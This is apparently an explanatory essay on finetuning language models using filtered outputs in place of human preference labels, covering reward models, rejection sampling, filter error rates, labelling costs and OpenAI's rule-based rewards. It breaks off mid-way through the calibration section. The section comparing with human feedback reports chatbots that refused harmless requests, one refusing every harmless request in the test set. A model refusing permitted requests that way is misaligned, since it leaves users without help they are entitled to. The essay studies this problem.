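# Finetuning language models on classifier-filtered outputs instead of human feedback

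## Human feedback finetuning and the filtered alternative

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result, called a base model, continues whatever text a user types. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a strong base model continuing a phrase about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to discuss gambling legislation and facts about the calendar year 2009. A finetuned model answered the same question in two sentences and stopped. Finetuning is the further training that turns a base model into one that responds this way.

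Finetuning requires a way to judge which outputs are good. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but for a summary or a piece of advice, developers have mostly relied on people, who compare two outputs to the same prompt and record which is better. Each record is called a preference label, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on many thousands of them. Because people's time is expensive, developers often filter outputs automatically instead. A model generates many outputs, a classifier or a second model accepts or rejects each one, and training continues on only the accepted outputs.

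### One prompt through RLHF

RLHF usually begins with a model that has already had some supervised finetuning (SFT), which is training to imitate given outputs, such as answers that people wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from a model trained this way to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a man of twenty who is nervous about his first ever date asks for tips. He and the woman will cycle to the beach the next day.

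A labeler reads a post and two summaries of it, then picks the summary that would better convey the post to somebody who never sees it. For one post, the SFT model's summary opens "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago" and includes a question about what to bring. A summary from a model already finetuned on human feedback opens "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach". If the labeler picks the second because it mentions that this is the poster's first date, which explains the nerves, that choice is one preference label. The team published 64,832 such comparisons, using summaries from both kinds of model.

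Preference labels then go into fitting a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The usual bridge between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. With x for the prompt, A and B for the two outputs, and r for the reward model's score:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

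The chance that a person prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the "first ever date" summary leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction is larger.

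In the last stage the language model summarises fresh posts, the reward model scores each summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the model being trained, π_SFT is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty on an output grows as that output becomes more probable relative to the starting model. This keeps the model from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps training close to the kind of text on which there is some reason to trust the reward model.

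No human reads the summaries during this last stage. OpenAI's next large project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), applied the recipe to general instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 with no human labels. So RLHF already leaves most of the judging to a model, and that model is only roughly accurate. It predicted the choices of the labelers it had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of new labelers about 70% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model probably couldn't have done much better.

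### The same prompt through a filter

The filtered pipeline has five steps. The scores below are invented, but the post is the same one.

1. Collect prompts. The Reddit post goes into a pool with thousands of others. Nobody needs to write a summary of it.
2. Generate candidates. The generator, the model whose outputs the pipeline will screen, produces a dozen summaries of the post. Successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, according to Lambert, with enough randomness in the sampling that the outputs differ.
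3. Score them. The filter gives each summary a number between 0 and 1. A filter can be a classifier, a reward model, a program that runs tests, or an LLM judge, meaning a language model with a prompt that tells it to grade outputs.
4. Keep those above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, the "first ever date" summary passes at 0.91 and two others pass with it. The "girl I met a few days ago" summary scores 0.64 and drops out with eight more.
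5. Train on what is kept. The three survivors become SFT examples, exactly as if a person had written them.

The model being finetuned is often the one that generated the outputs, and the process can be repeated with the improved model. This technique is most often called rejection sampling or rejection-sampling finetuning. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) traces two early forms, RAFT and ReST, to 2023. RAFT alternates between sampling, filtering by reward and finetuning, while ReST separates growing the dataset from improving the model. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the technique as a standard paradigm for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

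In RLHF, a low score pushes the model away from the output that earned it. The filtered pipeline instead discards the nine failed summaries, so the model gets no training signal that they were worse. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), each round of training maximises a weighted sum of log-probabilities, in which an output's weight reflects how likely it is to earn a high reward. An accept-or-reject filter is the special case where every weight is one or zero, so rejected outputs drop out of the sum.

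The fourth step requires choosing how to select outputs. Lambert illustrates this with a table of scores for five prompts with four outputs each. Taking the best output per prompt gives one example for every prompt, including one whose best score is only 0.6. Taking the five highest-scoring outputs overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth. A fixed threshold of 0.75 on the same table would keep three outputs and leave two of the five prompts with no examples.

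A fixed threshold has another problem when the filter is a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that only differences in score affect the choices predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding five points to every score therefore leaves the fit to the labels unchanged. So does adding five points to the scores for just one prompt, since people only compare outputs for the same prompt. Both OpenAI teams shifted their finished scores so that human-written outputs averaged zero, which fixes the overall level but not the level for each prompt. A cutoff of 0.8 on such a scale has no meaning until someone checks it against outputs of known quality.

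Real pipelines tend to combine several tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. Fixed rules checked some answers. An LLM judge, given the question and a reference answer, marked others "correct" or "incorrect". The company also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs.

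*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather reporting, uses a program to filter the model's attempts. The program accepts an attempt only if the answer earns full credit, the model called the tool the question requires, and the output passes several format checks. About 32% of the smaller model's attempts earned full credit with the required tool, compared with 55% for a larger model, and the pipeline kept at most two attempts per question. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which concerns models that act in the physical world, combines a score threshold that varies by task with an LLM critic that rejects poor reasoning even when the answer is right. About a million examples remained after filtering.

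### Where people remain

Although these pipelines finetune on filtered outputs instead of human feedback, they all still rely on people to write the rules, label a small set of outputs for building or checking the filter (the reference sample), and inspect what comes out.

Writing the rules takes considerable work. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) built a system that scores how a chatbot handles unsafe requests. They started with a written policy on what counts as an unsafe request and how the model should respond to each kind. They broke it into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a refusal contains judgemental language, and had a language model assess each one. Human labelers need such rules just as much. In one of the team's experiments, some labelers favoured answers on self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to someone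 in another country.

Researchers labelled a small reference sample of 518 outputs by hand and tuned the grader's prompts against it. Without that sample, they could not have told a good grader from a useless one. The smallest model they tried answered about 44% of the yes-or-no grading questions correctly, which is worse than chance, while the largest answered about 94% correctly.

Descriptions of finetuning tend to leave out the work people do checking outputs. At DeepSeek, annotators rewrote some of the model's reasoning into a more natural style, a language model imitated their rewrites at scale, and people then verified the results. Annotators also checked the accuracy of outputs on a separate set of prompts outside the reasoning domains. The company's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes replacing the conventional reward model with a language model that grades against written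 criteria, while still using a minimal set of human annotations.

Filtered pipelines sometimes depend on people more than the method's name suggests. If the filter is a reward model fitted to human preference labels, every accepted output depends on those labels, and the pipeline avoids only the reinforcement learning. A filter that compares answers with an answer key depends on whoever wrote the key. How much human judgement filtering replaces therefore has to be assessed for each pipeline.

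### Automatic labelling and filtering

The term "AI feedback" often covers both automatic labelling, which marks every output or pair and keeps them all, and filtering, which discards some. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a form of labelling. A model labels which of two outputs is better, both outputs stay in the dataset, and a reward model learns from the pair. The grader that Mu and colleagues built is also a labeller, since its scores go directly into reinforcement learning and no output is discarded.

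Filtering also needs a labeller, because outputs must be scored before any can be dropped. Its mistakes have different effects from those in human feedback finetuning, where a wrong preference label trains the reward model to prefer the worse output. If a filter wrongly rejects an output, training only loses one usable example, but if it wrongly accepts one, the model learns to imitate it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* sits between the two methods, because it still filters but works on parts of an output. A critic model marks individual steps in an agent's failed attempts, so that training can use the sound steps and skip the bad ones.

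### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are good. The share of good outputs before any filtering, here 40%, is the base rate. A filter then accepts 450 of the 1,000:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 360 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Bad outputs | 90 (false positives) | 510 (true negatives) | 600 |
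| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good (360 out of 450, or 80%). Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of good outputs that the filter accepts (360 out of 400, or 90%). A false positive is a bad output that the filter accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that the filter accepts (90 out of 600, or 15%).

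The FPR of 15% is the share of bad outputs that the classifier accepts. The training set is the 450 accepted outputs, and 20% of them are bad. The gap between the two figures depends on the base rate, so choosing a threshold requires taking the base rate into account.

The table also assumes that we know which 400 outputs are good. In mathematics, an answer key may settle this. For summaries, people have to label a reference sample, and they often disagree. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries, they agreed with each other 73% of the time. Precision on such a task therefore depends on who did the labeling.

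Here and throughout, "positive" means accepted as good. Much of the literature on harmful content uses the reverse, because a moderation classifier is built to find bad text. Mu and colleagues, for example, count bad items as positives when they mention a grader's higher "precision when labeling disallowed content". Under that convention, the filter in the table has a precision of 93% (510 of the 550 outputs it flags are bad) and a recall of 85% (it flags 510 of the 600 bad outputs). Its false positives are the 40 good outputs it flagged, which the table lists as false negatives.

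## What human preference labels cost and what filtering saves

A preference label costs money mainly because somebody has to read two outputs before choosing one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated the price of a label for Reddit summarization, where a post and its two summaries together average 304 words. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words in 2023, so one comparison came to $0.67.

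### Why labels cost what they do

Labels cost much less when there is less to read. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six German speakers £9 an hour to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The median comment in their collection was 14 words long. The 6,650 judgements in the main round took 18 paid hours, or about ten seconds each. The whole study cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or $0.083 per comment.

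That figure differs slightly from the price of a single judgement, about $0.05, because three raters judged 950 of the comments and all six judged 250. Extra raters protect against one person's mistake or unusual taste, but each costs as much as the first. With three raters on every comparison, the $0.67 summary label would cost about $2.

Lambert puts the 2026 price of human preference data at $1 or more per label, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Labelers for mathematics and coding need scarcer skills, so buyers have to book them weeks ahead. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, and the buyer can expect to throw out a good part of the early batches while both sides work out what the instructions mean.

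Changing the raters' instructions also costs money. Hakimi and colleagues began with a single question about hostility, and their raters barely agreed (0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then split the question in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. A developer who makes a change like this after collecting labels has to buy many of them again, because raters gave the old labels in response to a different question.

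Labels also become outdated even when the rules stay the same. A reward model learns from outputs that the language model produced before reinforcement learning, and training then changes the kind of outputs the language model produces. Lee and colleagues note that developers can periodically train a new reward model, though this takes time. With human feedback, it also requires new labels. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. *Multilingual Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, cites an estimate that the preference data for Llama 2 cost about $8 million.

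The cost of human labels doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has, since two summaries take as long to read whether a small model or a very large one wrote them. Stronger models do change who can judge the outputs, because a crowd worker can choose between two summaries of a Reddit post but probably not between two proofs. Labels can also become outdated sooner if developers retrain stronger models more often. Parameter count does affect the cost of generating outputs. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used the largest GPT-3 model to write 165,000 everyday events, and a smaller one for some 12 million inferences about them because the largest was too expensive.

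### What a model charges for the same work

Lee and colleagues priced a model's label at $0.06, about an eleventh of the human price. They assumed GPT-4's 2023 rates, 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of reasoning. They doubled the total because they asked for each judgement twice, swapping the order of the summaries, since models tend to favour a summary in a particular position. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and hiring experts, which would raise the human figure, and the cost of setting up the model, which would raise the model's figure. Training on either kind of label gave similar results.

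The price gap has widened since. Lambert estimates that a label from a frontier model in 2026 costs under $0.01, so a human label costs at least a hundred times as much.

West and colleagues estimated the cost of 609,000 commonsense statements written by people at $40,000, or about $0.06 each, and the cost of 6.5 million written by GPT-3 at $6,000, or about $0.001 each. The ratio is about 60 to 1, but the human price is for writing statements, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of preference labels. The cheaper collection still required human work, because its filter was trained on 10,000 human judgements. Workers earned $0.17 per 30-second task, so those judgements cost at most $1,700 in wages.

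The hate-speech study is more informative, because Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on both kinds of label and compared the results. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28 at late-2025 prices, or about $0.001 each. An earlier pass to find comments about immigration cost another $6. The team then trained four small language models as classifiers and scored each by its F1 (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over the two classes.

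When trained on 3,800 labels of each kind, the classifiers did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with human labels, or slightly better. When trained on all 24,774 of GPT-5.2's usable training labels, which cost $28 instead of $316, they beat the human-trained versions on three of the four. The largest gap was 0.771 to the human-trained version's 0.726. On the fourth, the human-trained version scored higher, 0.740 to 0.718.

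I don't think these results clearly favour the cheap labels. Classifiers trained on them were more confident in their errors, 11–30% of which had confidence above 0.90, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. This is a problem for filtering because raising the threshold removes only the errors with lower confidence. Every version of the models also flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. The researchers could measure these problems only because people had labelled 1,200 comments for evaluation.

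Cheap labels also make it easier to change the rules, because a developer can relabel the whole collection for another $28.

### What developers spend on human data

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

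This comparison inflates the ratio of revenue to computing cost. It counts revenue from every product the companies sold to every customer, but only the computing cost of the final training runs of selected models. As Zhu and Kang acknowledge in their footnotes, that cost leaves out the earlier research and the building of data centres.

Their claim that labelling costs grew 88-fold in a year is even harder to accept. They attribute the growth largely to Mercor, whose annualized revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. An increase of that size could not make a total that includes Scale AI's $870 million grow 88-fold, so the figure probably averages the growth rates of separate companies.

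One of Zhu and Kang's two case studies is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that cost about $500,000 to train with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 of human work per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. But $100 is a price for expert-written problems and answers. At Lambert's price of $1 to $10 per preference label, 140,000 labels would cost $140,000 to $1.4 million, or roughly 0.3 to 3 times as much as the computing.

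More recent figures have the same problem. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, with about 91% coming from makers of foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. That would be roughly $410 million in six months for human work of every kind.

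How much of the spending on human data goes to preference labels is unknown. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes a business that evaluates and trains models for AI labs and, increasingly, other companies. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), followed a writer who joined several hundred people on one Mercor project. They wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, and each task took hours. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but this figure also covers more than preference labels.

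Some of this money pays for filtering, since an automatic grader can use the criteria that Mercor's contractors write. Industry revenue can therefore keep rising even as developers buy fewer preference labels.

### The cost of one kept example

A filtered pipeline pays for every candidate, including those it throws away. It also pays for the reference sample, once, however many examples it keeps:

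$$\text{cost per kept example} = \frac{g + s}{a} + \frac{R \times p}{N}$$

Here g is the cost of generating one candidate, s is the cost of scoring it, and a is the fraction of candidates the filter accepts. R is the number of labels in the reference sample, p is the price per label, and N is the number of examples kept.

Suppose generating and scoring a candidate costs $0.06 and the filter accepts 40%. Each kept example then costs $0.15 before any human work. A reference sample of 10,000 labels at $0.67 adds $6,700 to the whole project:

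| Examples kept | Generation and scoring, each | Reference sample, each | Total, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.15 | $6.70 | $6.85 |
| 12,900 | $0.15 | $0.52 | $0.67 |
| 100,000 | $0.15 | $0.07 | $0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.15 | $0.01 | $0.16 |

At $0.67 per human label, the pipeline breaks even with human labelling once it has kept about 12,900 examples, which is the $6,700 price of its 10,000 reference labels divided by the $0.52 saved on each example. Even if generation and scoring were free, the break-even point would fall only to 10,000. A smaller reference sample lowers it much more, to about 670 examples at the same prices with the 518 labels that Mu and colleagues used to tune their grader.

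The acceptance rate matters most in large projects. At $0.06 per candidate, filtering can never cost less than a $0.67 label if the filter accepts fewer than about 9% of candidates. Keeping only the best of 30 outputs, which is at the upper end of the usual range, would cost $1.80 per example at $0.06 per candidate, or $0.30 at $0.01.

A better generator can therefore be worth a higher price. At the success rates in *Zephyrus-R1* (55% against 32%), and before any cap on attempts per question, the larger model could cost 1.7 times as much per attempt and still produce usable examples at the same price. West and colleagues instead suggest generating more from a cheap model and filtering more strictly. Their strictest setting kept 38% of the statements, which raises the cost to about $0.003 per kept statement, including the human judgements. That is still around a twentieth of the human price.

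The formula makes filtering look somewhat better than it is because it counts bad outputs that the filter accepts as if they were useful. For the filter in the earlier table, a cost of $0.06 per candidate works out to $0.13 per accepted output, but $0.17 per accepted output that is good.

The reference sample can also become outdated, for the same reason preference labels do. If the generator changes enough to need 10,000 new labels each round, every round has to keep 12,900 examples to break even. Writing separate criteria for each prompt adds a cost that does not shrink as the project grows. Two hours of a professional's time costs $90 per prompt at $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement that led the writer to Mercor.

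Finally, a preference label and a kept example aren't interchangeable. The break-even point compares their costs but doesn't measure how much a model learns from each.

### Stopping failures early

The filter usually checks a candidate only after the generator has finished it, so a rejected candidate takes as much compute as an accepted one. Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026), in *Know When To Fold 'Em*, reduce this waste by checking outputs partway through. Their system generates a problem and its solution in stages. After each stage, it applies simple rules to detect faulty arithmetic, signs of invented content and broken formatting, and stops if a check fails. In one example, the model multiplied 3 by 60 where the problem called for 4 by 60. The early check stopped the attempt after 254 tokens, instead of the 875 that would have been generated before a final check.

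The saving depends on how much of the work still lies ahead when an attempt stops:

$$\text{saving per candidate} = \sum_{t} c_t \times P(\text{stopped before stage } t)$$

where c_t is the cost of stage t. Suppose the $0.06 candidate costs $0.01 in its first stage, $0.02 in its second and $0.03 in its third. The checks stop 20% of attempts after the first stage and another 20% after the second. The second stage then saves 20% of $0.02 and the third saves 40% of $0.03, or $0.016 in all. The average candidate now costs $0.044, and a kept example costs $0.11 instead of $0.15 before the reference sample. Over a million kept examples that is a saving of nearly $40,000, though the break-even point only moves from 12,900 to about 12,000.

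Chowdhury and colleagues report 11–77% fewer tokens across five fairly small models and seven sets of math and science questions. Their main comparison uses the same full-generation baseline for all five models, so part of that range may reflect how long each model's answers tend to be.

They also measured how often the early checks are wrong. They let one model finish 1,000 outputs on each set of questions, then replayed the checks to see which ones they would have stopped. On average, the checks would have stopped 3.2% of the good outputs, and they would have let 6% to 11% of the bad ones, depending on the question set, reach the final evaluation. Losing 3.2% of the good outputs barely changes the $0.11.

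The paper also offers a proof that early stopping does not bias the expected quality of what remains. The proof concerns an average over all attempts, stopped or not, so the checks could still discard one kind of good answer more often than another. The method is easiest to apply where a rule can catch a mistake halfway through. A rule can do this in arithmetic, but a half-written summary of a Reddit post may have little to check besides its formatting.

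## Building the classifier that screens outputs

Most filters belong to one of five kinds, which differ in what they take in and what they return:

| Filter | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | The output, sometimes with its prompt | A probability that people would accept it |
| LLM judge | The prompt, the output and written instructions | A grade, or the probability that the judge answers "yes" |
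| Reward model with a cutoff | The prompt and the output | A number on no fixed scale |
| The model's own confidence | The prompt, the output and several other answers to the same prompt | A score for agreement and self-rated confidence |
| Program or test | A final answer or a piece of code, with an answer key or test cases | Pass or fail |

A trained classifier needs several thousand human judgements. For *I2D2*, Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022) used a small language model, GPT-2 XL, to write about 16 million general statements, such as "A board game should have at least two players." Crowd workers judged whether about 12,000 statements were true, and the team trained a small classifier on their answers. The critic of West and colleagues is the same kind of filter.

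The team compared this critic with a simpler option, perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Ranking statements by the critic's scores gave an average precision of 0.92 across all thresholds, while ranking them by GPT-3's perplexity gave 0.82. About 82% of GPT-3's statements were true, so if the 0.82 was measured only on GPT-3's statements, perplexity did no better than a random order.

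An off-the-shelf LLM judge can work without further training. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) used one with 3.8 billion parameters to rate pairs of instructions and answers from 1 to 5, and kept the pairs that scored at least 4. Filtering this way improved the models trained on the data. A five-point scale allows only a few thresholds, but the probabilities the judge assigns to its next word can give a finer score. For example, if the judge answers a yes-or-no question and gives "yes" 72% and "no" 8%, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9.

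A reward model's scores can be higher overall for some prompts than for others, so a fixed cutoff is risky. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, describes a cutoff that varies by prompt. The developers scored ten of their own model's responses to each prompt, then chose one response that outscored all ten and another that scored below the 20th percentile of the ten.

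These filters can make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites an LLM judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers in mathematics and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If 40% of the answers being screened were right, the judge's precision would be 62% and the reward model's 95%. However, the wrong answers used to test the reward model were artificially corrupted, and these may be easier to spot than a generator's real mistakes.

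A program always gives the same verdict on the same output, but it first has to find the answer in the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, searched for phrases such as "the answer is (C)" in the outputs of two models. On 61 of 1,351 mathematics questions, the search found no answer from either model in five attempts. A program that filtered this way would reject all those attempts, including any that were right.

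### Filtering by the model's own confidence

Confidence-based filtering needs no human labels. *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) describes one such method, Auto-Filter. A model generates several answers to a prompt, and Auto-Filter measures how closely they agree in meaning with the answer being checked. The model also rates its confidence that this answer is good. Auto-Filter combines the two measures into a score between 0 and 1 and drops every answer that scores below the median.

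Chen and Mueller tested this on existing datasets, after corrupting 20% of the answers, and not on freshly generated outputs. They finetuned GPT-3.5 on the half that each method kept and measured its accuracy:

| Training data | SQuAD (reading) | Emails | DROP (reading with arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 64.5% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Random half | 62.9% | 43.0% | 65.2% |
| Best half by a 1–5 grade | 78.4% | 39.7% | 73.0% |
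| Best half by confidence | 81.5% | 46.7% | 71.7% |

Filtering by confidence beat keeping a random half of the answers on all three, but it did not always beat asking the model for a grade. The median is also a crude cutoff. The researchers had corrupted only 20% of the answers, so at least three-fifths of those Auto-Filter discarded were uncorrupted. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree with one another, so this kind of filter will probably miss the mistake.

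### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

The grader that Mu and colleagues built at OpenAI shows how much work a good LLM judge can take. Their policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. If a user asks for malware, the chatbot should give a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. If a user wants to self-harm, it should give a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. It should answer harmless questions, such as how to steal a base in baseball.

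The grader answers 21 yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology. The team split the policy into these questions because language models judged single questions more accurately than they applied a whole policy at once. For each question, the grader gives the probability of "yes" as a number between 0 and 1.

The reference sample contained 518 synthetic responses: 268 to requests that the chatbot should answer, 132 to requests that call for a hard refusal and 118 to requests that call for a soft one. The researchers ran the grader on these responses, studied its mistakes, reworded the prompts and tried again.

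A linear formula then combines the grader's probabilities with the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

R_RM comes from a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the type of response.

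The team fitted the weights on synthetic responses, four to a prompt, whose correct order followed from the rules. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the four could be an ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and a harmful answer. Fitting minimises this penalty for each pair:

$$\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better}))$$

Suppose the reward model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a good refusal 1.5. On those scores alone, the penalty is 1.5. Now add the grader's probabilities that each answer refuses and that it contains disallowed content, weighted +1 and −2. The refusal, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, totals 2.46. The harmful answer, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95, totals 0.12. The refusal now leads by more than one point, so the penalty falls to zero. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

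### The size of the grader

Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes. The ranking errors below are the share of comparisons in which the total reward put a flawed response above the ideal one:

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Accuracy on statements | Ranking errors, should answer | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 32.7% | 5.2% | 23.2% |
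| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 17.3% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The 93.6% is probably a little high for new outputs, because the researchers measured it on the same labelled set they used to tune the prompts.

A grader with 43.8% accuracy could still rank hard refusals with few errors, probably in part because fitting can give a negative weight to a probability that is usually high when it should be low. The probabilities may also vary in ways that help the ranking even when the grader's answer is always "yes".

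Accuracy can also make a useless grader look good. On whether a response contained disallowed content, the extra small grader was right 7.4% of the time and the small one 92.5%. These add up to almost 100%, as they would if the extra small grader nearly always answered "yes" and the small one nearly always answered "no". Most of the labelled responses contained nothing disallowed, so a grader that always answered "no" would look accurate but catch nothing. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes the same problem with judges that accept almost everything when most outputs are good. The gap between the TPR and the FPR is a better measure because it is zero for any grader that always gives the same answer.

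The team also trained medium-sized chatbots with each grader. Safety stayed about the same, but chatbots trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. As grader size increased, the style of the refusals got worse before it got better. The researchers think that small graders mostly reward refusing, so the chatbot learns to refuse well but too often. With mid-sized graders, it learns to refuse less but not in the right style. Only the largest grader led to both fewer refusals and the right style.

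### The comparison with human feedback

For the human baseline, OpenAI gave the same safety prompts to annotators who had spent several months on similar work. For each prompt, the annotators sampled four responses from a model, rated them from 1 to 7, and either copied or wrote an ideal response. These ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data, alongside a much larger set on helpfulness.

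The first chatbot trained this way refused every harmless request in the test set. The instructions had not specified how often annotators should include a bad refusal among the responses to harmless requests, and only a third of those requests had one. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers replaced one response to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained the chatbot again. The retrained chatbot is the baseline in their results.

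The F1 in this study combines the share of responses without unsafe content (a) with the share of harmless requests that the chatbot did not refuse (b):

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

It describes the finished chatbot, not the accuracy of a classifier. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which chatbot had written them:

| Training data | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
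|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based chatbot came out ahead because it refused far fewer harmless requests, though it was less safe than the human-feedback chatbot. Even the chatbot with no safety training beat the human-feedback chatbot on this measure, although it avoided unsafe content on only 69.3% of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. The rule-based chatbot avoided it on 96.0% and the human-feedback chatbot on 99.8%. A developer who worried mainly about unsafe content could reasonably prefer the human data.

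I also wouldn't treat 91.7 as the best that human feedback can do. Much of the trouble came from the mix of examples, which better instructions might have fixed. The grader's advantage was that the team could correct its mistakes by rewording a prompt instead of collecting new ratings.

The grader mainly supplied rewards, but the team also used it to filter synthetic responses. They replaced responses that lacked the intended traits and used the ideal ones as SFT examples. In medium-sized chatbots, adding these examples without the rule-based reward raised F1 on an automated test from 89.9 to 92.3, and the full method reached 94.1. The filtered examples may therefore account for about half of the gain, though each figure has a margin of error of around one point.

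### Calibration and precision

A filter is calibrated if its scores match how often outputs are good, so 90% of the outputs that score about 0.9 should be good. To check this, a developer groups a reference sample by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its outputs that people accept. If people accept only 38 of 50 outputs that score around 0.9, the filter is overconfident, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to about a 76% chance that an output is good.

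An overconfident filter can still rank outputs correctly, in which case the developer only has to convert its scores into calibrated probabilities. The developer can then predict precision before anyone labels the accepted outputs. For example, if 450 accepted outputs have an average calibrated score of 0.8, about 90 are bad.

Precision itself is easy to estimate. The developer draws a random sample of accepted outputs and asks people to label them. If people accept 160 out of 200, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of:

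$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} = 0.80 \pm 0.055$$

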